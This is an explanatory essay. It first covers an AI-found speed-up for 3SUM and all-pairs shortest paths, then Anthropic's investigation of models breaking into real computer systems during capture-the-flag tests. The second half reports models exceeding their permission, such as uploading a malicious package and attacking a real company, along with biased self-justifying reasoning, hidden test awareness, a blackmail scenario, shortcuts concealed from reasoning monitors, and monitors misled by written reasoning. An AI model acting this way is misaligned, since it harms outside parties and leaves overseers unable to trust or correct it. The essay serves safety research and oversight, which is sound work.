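The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. In the list −5, 1, 4, 9, the first three do. For a list of n numbers, the textbook method takes time proportional to n². The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the shortest distance between every two points in a network. For n points, the classical methods take time proportional to n³. Decades of work had sped both up without lowering either exponent. Many researchers assumed that nobody could lower them, and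 used this assumption to argue that other problems were also hard. The new exponents are 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for APSP.

The improvement has no immediate practical value. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone would save about 1% of the steps, and the algorithm's constant factors are enormous. But any reduction in the exponent was enough to refute the assumptions.

Both results come from a faster way to compute selected entries in a product of two matrices. Suppose X records which of D clubs each of N people belongs to, and Y does the same for another N people. Each entry of the product XY is then the number of clubs that one person in the first group shares with one person in the second. The product has N² entries, but suppose only N²/√D of them are wanted. Computing these one at a time takes about N²·√D operations, and computing the whole product by a known fast method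 takes slightly more than N². The new method takes about N²/D^0.063, which is fewer than the number of entries in the full product.

The algorithm builds on a method that Coppersmith published in 1982, which repeatedly splits a large matrix product into smaller ones until only single multiplications remain. The splits form a tree whose leaves are these multiplications. Each split uses an identity of Schönhage's that computes two small matrix products at once with ten multiplications. The new idea is to skip every branch that does not lead to a wanted entry.

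Alman and Vassilevska Williams show that computing all the wanted entries takes only about N²/D^(1/18) multiplications. This saving isn't obvious, because each entry has just one multiplication that is used for no other entry, and most multiplications contribute to many entries. The preparatory additions take little computation because each depends only on X or only on Y, so the algorithm can do them once and reuse the results. The simplest version of the theorem requires N to be at least D¹⁸, which is about 69 billion people in each group even with four clubs.

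To show that the matrix problem was hard, researchers had designed reductions that rewrite 3SUM and APSP as that problem, so a fast solution to it would also solve the other two quickly. The same reductions now extend the new speed-up to 3SUM, APSP and dozens of related problems.

### Who did what

The model found this algorithm while working on a different task. An Anthropic employee had asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. It instead found a faster way to solve that problem, first for typical inputs and then for all inputs. The session produced 16 million tokens without any human input.

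Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026. The core of their paper is essentially that algorithm, with a different presentation and different numerical parameters. They replaced one of the model's reductions with established ones, which made the link to earlier research clearer. They also turned the method into a data structure that can answer queries about single entries without knowing the queries in advance, and used it to refute parts of three further conjectures.

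These additions are better evidence of understanding than a clear summary would be, because they required the two researchers to use the idea where the model had not. The researchers can also explain the idea's limits. Before the discovery, they had tried similar approaches with better-known identities and failed. They now attribute the success to properties of Schönhage's identity, in particular its sparsity and the way the entries share multiplications. They also note that avoiding one intermediate problem in the APSP algorithm would lower the exponent from about 2.9994 to about 2.9983, but they left this out to keep the paper simple.

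The two researchers used Claude throughout for writing, figures and checking mathematical details, so their paper can't show how much they would have understood without it. They are also leading specialists, like the grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero, and Vassilevska Williams had helped to devise several of the reductions. They wrote the main section for non-experts, but how well non-experts can follow it is a separate question.

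### Checking a proof and understanding it

After the paper was finished, an Anthropic model proved its main results in Lean, including the new bounds for 3SUM and APSP with whole numbers. The proofs establish that those theorems are true, but they add little to the understanding of why skipping branches works, which the two researchers had already explained.

A result can also be checked without such an explanation. A Claude model has proved Valiant's conjecture, which concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient methods for computing determinants of any size, and the conjecture is that there is no comparably efficient method for permanents that uses only additions and multiplications. The model's paper is 70 pages long, and Lean accepted the proof, but NDTV quotes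 this sentence from Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

The documentation adds that Lean checks the statements in the formal files, but not whether those statements express everything in the paper. People still have to check that by reading the definitions and the theorem, which is much less work than following the argument. Someone could do it well without being able to explain why permanents are hard to compute.

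Large releases make it more likely that people will stop there. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that one OpenAI model produced 722 manuscripts, using an average of three hours' worth of computing per solution. OpenAI soon withdrew three of them, none of which had a Lean proof. Proof checkers can handle that volume, but nobody has a comparable way to speed up the kind of work that Alman and Vassilevska Williams did on a single algorithm.

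Their work also explains the algorithm, not the model that found it. Their simplified version need not resemble the model's own reasoning, because any valid proof is enough. A reconstruction of a network must meet the stricter condition of following the steps that the network itself takes. ARC's hand-built network with 22 neurons may not meet this condition.

Russell Impagliazzo, one of the two computer scientists who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, regrets this loss. When OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had refuted the hypothesis, he said in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that people who solve a problem also share the thinking that led them there, which is often more valuable than the solution. He considers access to the model the closest substitute. Researchers with access could ask the model to explain its thinking or look for an explanation in its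 activations, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of a two-digit sum is a reason not to rely on the model's own account alone.

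## Inspecting a model without a full reconstruction

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to explain why several of its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. It could not wait for a full reconstruction of the models, since ARC has not managed one even for an AlgZoo network with 432 parameters. Instead, it reran the models under altered conditions and used tools that read a few properties from activations. Anthropic published the results in September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

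### What the investigators wanted to know

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice target and retrieve a secret. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 outside machines installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into outside systems, after trying and failing to abandon a task that had become impossible.

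Anthropic had described three of the incidents on July 30, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. At the time, it considered them closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. The main evidence was that Claude kept calling the internet simulated in its written reasoning. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

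Mythos 5 might have made an honest mistake, in which case better information should have stopped it. Or it might have favoured whatever reading of the evidence let it continue, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning. The transcript could read the same in both cases. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief, but they could test what the model did when the evidence changed.

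### Changing the evidence and running the model again

The investigators first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the clues. They showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the incident by itself, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time. The comparison is slightly unfair because the copies were answering a direct question and hadn't read a prompt that ruled out internet access. But the gap is large enough to show that the model could recognise the clues and that the earlier context changed how it interpreted them.

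The investigators then cut transcripts off just before important actions, edited the evidence, and ran the models from that point many times. Anthropic calls this resampling.

| Model | Edit to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | It notes that the target may be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but still acts outside its sandbox in about 45% |
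| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host is on the public internet | It never uploads the package by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company has existed for years | It acts against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | It acts against the company in 23% of runs, mostly just reading data |

Opus 4.7's mistake was about permission. It had already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. Mythos 5's behaviour is more worrying, because moderate evidence changed what it wrote but not what it did. Its stated belief that it was in a simulation therefore can't have been the whole reason for its actions, although a blunt enough statement did stop the upload.

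Momentum may explain part of this. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when it had just read a reminder to leave other systems alone, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. The method may exaggerate this tendency, since every rerun starts from a transcript that already contains the model's misbehaviour.

Reruns also showed that one transcript is weak evidence of how a model usually behaves. The research model's decision to stop looks like good judgement, but when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time.

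The models answered direct questions inconsistently. Opus 4.7 said in 75% of its answers that it had permission to access the company's system, but it always admitted that it had none when the investigators asked who had granted it. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when it was told that the answer was a private note its operators wouldn't read.

### Probes

None of these experiments required access to the model's activations. The simplest tool that uses them is the linear probe, which Bush and colleagues used to read planned routes in Sokoban. To build a probe for false statements, for example, a researcher records activations from many statements already labelled true or false. Training then adjusts a list of weights w and a constant b so that

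p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·x + b))

is close to 1 when the activations x come from a false statement and close to 0 otherwise. If the activations are (2, 1), the weights are (1.5, −1) and b is −1, the total w·x + b is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and p is about 0.73.

Researchers usually test a probe on examples left out of its training. A high score can still be misleading if the training and test examples share an accidental pattern. If most of the false statements in both sets were about geography, the probe may have learned to detect geography rather than falsehood. A harder test uses a different kind of example, such as false statements about chemistry, or lies that a model tells to achieve something rather than on instruction.

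Even an accurate probe can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one transcript in 10,000 contains deception, and a probe catches 99% of those cases but also flags 1% of the honest transcripts. In a million transcripts, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag 9,999. Anthropic faced a similar problem when it searched for further incidents. A first filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed them all, and the search turned up the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

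A probe also detects only what its training labels distinguish. Anthropic ran probes trained to detect cyberattacks over the actions in three of the incidents, and they flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. Many of those turns came before the model had reached the public internet. The flags were reasonable, since the exercise consisted of hacking, but they could not show when a model had moved from its assigned target to someone else's computer.

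Finally, a probe may detect information that the model does not use. Researchers can test for this by steering (adding or subtracting the probe's pattern), as Bush and colleagues did in Sokoban.

### Translating activations into text

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Two newer tools describe activations in words, so they can bring up something unexpected.

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert an activation into the oracle's input, where a word would normally go, and ask a question about it, such as whether the original text described a crime. They know the right answers because they have the original text, and training adjusts the oracle until its answers match. They can then test it on new kinds of questions, or on a model in which they have planted a secret. The oracle may mislead by guessing from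 context. If an activation comes from a story about a burglary, the oracle is likely to answer "someone is hiding something" even if the activation contains nothing about hiding.

Anthropic used natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which don't need labelled answers. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an NLA's two parts, a verbalizer that turns an activation into text and a reconstructor that turns the text back into an activation. Reinforcement learning trains the two together to bring the reconstructed activation as close as possible to the original. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder with a paragraph of English in place of the list of features.

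This training rewards a description for producing an accurate copy, whether or not the description is true. Suppose that the text "a payment page" gives a copy with an error of 0.20, and "a real payment page" gives one with an error of 0.19. Training favours the second text, even if the improvement has nothing to do with whether the model took the page to be genuine. It also doesn't penalise a false detail that has no effect on the copy. Anthropic warns that NLAs can confabulate, so as well as looking for a good reconstruction score, investigators need to check whether a description recurs when they run the verbalizer again and whether a different method supports it.

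The Decoder also reports an earlier use of NLAs in a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model could blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down, but it refused. Its written reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but the NLA text included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The NLA measure of test awareness exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, while the model's written mentions of a test stayed near zero in most of the 16. The readings are plausible because the situations were tests, but the verbalizer is also a language model and might recognise a contrived story by itself.

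### What the activations added to the investigation

Anthropic combined NLAs with the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a particular word in a large collection of text. If an activation resembles the average before "perhaps", the model may be representing doubt. The T-lens gives only a score for each word, so it can't produce a made-up explanation as an NLA can. Anthropic gives more weight to a finding that both tools support.

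Results from both the T-lens and the NLA suggested that Mythos 5 had doubts about whether its environment was simulated that it did not write down. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens found signs of uncertainty at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 234 actions, the model wrote that its environment was simulated, but in 44 of these the NLA text indicated that it was real. In one of the 44, the model's reasoning mentioned a simulated Stripe checkout page, while the NLA text described a real one.

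"Real" is ambiguous here. A checkout page in an exercise might be real in the sense that it loads and accepts a card number. Interpreting the 44 cases also requires knowing how often NLAs describe things as real when a model is in an actual simulation.

The investigators also looked for rationalisation in Mythos 5's answers to their questions. They counted a signal only if it appeared in at least three of five NLA runs. Of the 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 met this threshold. The NLA text for one of them read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic offers an innocent explanation, that the NLA may simply have described the model's written argument that its environment was simulated.

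The evidence for the research model included a better comparison, between answers where it carried on with its task and answers where it stopped. In 210 answers, the model said that it wouldn't attack a real target but then carried on. NLAs gave a stable signal of rationalisation in ten of these, and no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that its targets were real and stopped. The difference is in the expected direction, but ten cases are too few to settle much.

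Anthropic calls the internal evidence about Mythos 5 inconclusive by itself and says it "weakly" suggests that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. That assessment seems about right. The investigators found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading. They are much more confident that it reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, and the transcripts and reruns support those conclusions even without the activations.

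Anthropic says it generally trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. This ranking is surprising, because the investigators had to correct a conclusion drawn from written reasoning. The reruns seem to be the strongest evidence, at least when they compare the same model under two conditions.

### How far to trust written reasoning

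Reasoning written before an action can affect that action, unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition, which came after the answer. When Anthropic started the research model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off in every rerun. It never backed off when the opening statement was that the environment was simulated, and it backed off in 14% of reruns when the opening was neutral.

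OpenAI and Apollo Research found a similar effect in a study that The Decoder describes. A model took covert actions more often when they removed its remarks about being tested from its reasoning, and less often when they added such remarks. But an inserted sentence may work like an instruction, so these experiments don't show that the sentences a model writes for itself have as much influence.

Biased reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic tested a monitor, built on Claude Opus 4.8, that reviews transcripts after the event. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor caught that incident only because the model wrote about the harm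 it had caused, and it flagged nothing in the actions and results alone. A monitor that checks each transcript both with and without the reasoning might therefore catch more than either check alone.

Training can make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally subjected a model's written reasoning to a penalty for taking shortcuts. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have overestimated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

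Anthropic has also exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on a document the company published in August 2026.

A model may also leave less reasoning to read because it needs to write less. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can work out an answer in its activations, the intermediate steps never appear in the text, even if the model isn't trying to conceal them.

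Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon* reports that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but that doing so lowers its performance on hard tasks. Monitoring written reasoning is therefore most useful when a model needs to write it out to complete the task. As models improve, fewer tasks will require this.

### Looking for the cause in training

The investigators also wanted to know where Mythos 5's biased reasoning came from. In about 0.025% of its reinforcement-learning episodes, the model justified reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that its environment was simulated. In one, it bought a ticket with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was working in a sandbox anyway. The websites in these exercises were mock-ups, so the model was right about that. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may learn to assume they are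 in one whenever they are unsure.

This is plausible, but the training records don't establish it. Justifications of this kind and milder forms of biased reasoning, such as looking for a loophole in the instructions, became less common during Mythos 5's training. If training had consistently rewarded them, they should have become more common. Anthropic found no single root cause.

An experiment gave clearer evidence about the influence of exercises that teach appropriate limits. Anthropic took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued its training with a wider range of these exercises. In one type, the task is impossible and the model earns a reward only by accepting failure. The investigators scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The copy averaged about 5.2 before the added training and about 2.8 after it, while the released Mythos 5 averaged about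 4.1.

Anthropic tried a few early versions of these exercises in one version of Mythos 5 but released another trained without them, partly because employees found the released version more usable and partly because the exercises seemed to make the model lazier. Anthropic now thinks that leaving them out was a mistake. Like the experiments in which Chen, Luo and Pan retrained Pythia models to make induction heads form earlier or later, Anthropic's experiment shows that a change in training affects a behaviour. It doesn't show how the behaviour works inside the model, but a company may not need to know that to reduce the behaviour.

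### Two laboratories change their priorities

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability originally hoped to find the circuits responsible for dishonesty or bias and redesign them, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes. By the time of the incidents, one leading team had already given up on reconstructing whole models, and a second has since changed its priorities.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that their team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to "pragmatic interpretability". The team now chooses problems that have to be solved for advanced AI to go well and that suit its particular skills, and it measures progress by experiment. Nanda had earlier led the reconstruction of the modular addition network.

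*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes its motivating example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise when it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests might not have carried over to ordinary use. Anthropic steered the model's activations to suppress that recognition. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda used this case to argue that a simple method can be more effective than a complex one. Steering requires an activation pattern that changes behaviour in the right way, but it doesn't require knowing how the model computes that pattern.

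Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. Lindsey wrote that the team had moved from trying to understand models completely towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Complete understanding had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving workable, and tools that do this were becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey's reasons for the change include the need to investigate incidents and the prospect that models' written reasoning will become less informative.

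The best argument for the pragmatic approach is that researchers can tell whether it works. They can measure a lie detector's error rate, but they have argued for years about how to explain small networks that add numbers. But they can usually measure success only on problems they already know about. Anthropic's tests before release gave no warning of the incidents. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted targets.

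The case for full explanations depends on such unforeseen situations. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could help people "set bounds on the range of possible errors". A probe for deception that finds nothing shows only that the activations did not match one pattern. To conclude that nothing else is wrong, researchers need to know what their tools have missed, which they could learn from a complete explanation.

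Nobody knows how to fully reconstruct the algorithms in a large model, and ARC's difficulties with a tiny one are a strong reason not to make safety depend on doing so soon. Cammarata's audit of neurons has made some people more optimistic. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz calls the work an important update but rejects the conclusion that interpretability will soon be solved.

Reconstructing single mechanisms could still help the pragmatic approach by providing known answers for testing other tools. For example, researchers know how Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line, so they could check whether an NLA trained on that model gives the right count and whether its output changes when they edit the count. They had no comparable way to check what Mythos 5 "really" thought about the internet.

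### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Each of these tools covers only part of a model's behaviour, but a company that releases a model has to judge its overall safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that misalignment in its models is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic bases the last claim on its experience with earlier models, an analysis of how it trained the current ones, and its alignment tests.

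METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but only as a best guess. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

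Limited capability offers reassurance only about current models. If a model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, reading its intentions matters less. Trusting a more capable model would require better evidence of what it is inclined to do, which is harder to get because an inclination may appear only in a situation that nobody has tested. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. The NLA results for Opus 4.6 are some evidence that models recognise tests without mentioning it in their written reasoning.

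The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. It removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's review. For a separate investigation of the four incidents, Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

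Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check how the model handled the evidence in its written reasoning. The transcript doesn't include the activations, so researchers would need access to the model to repeat that part of the analysis.
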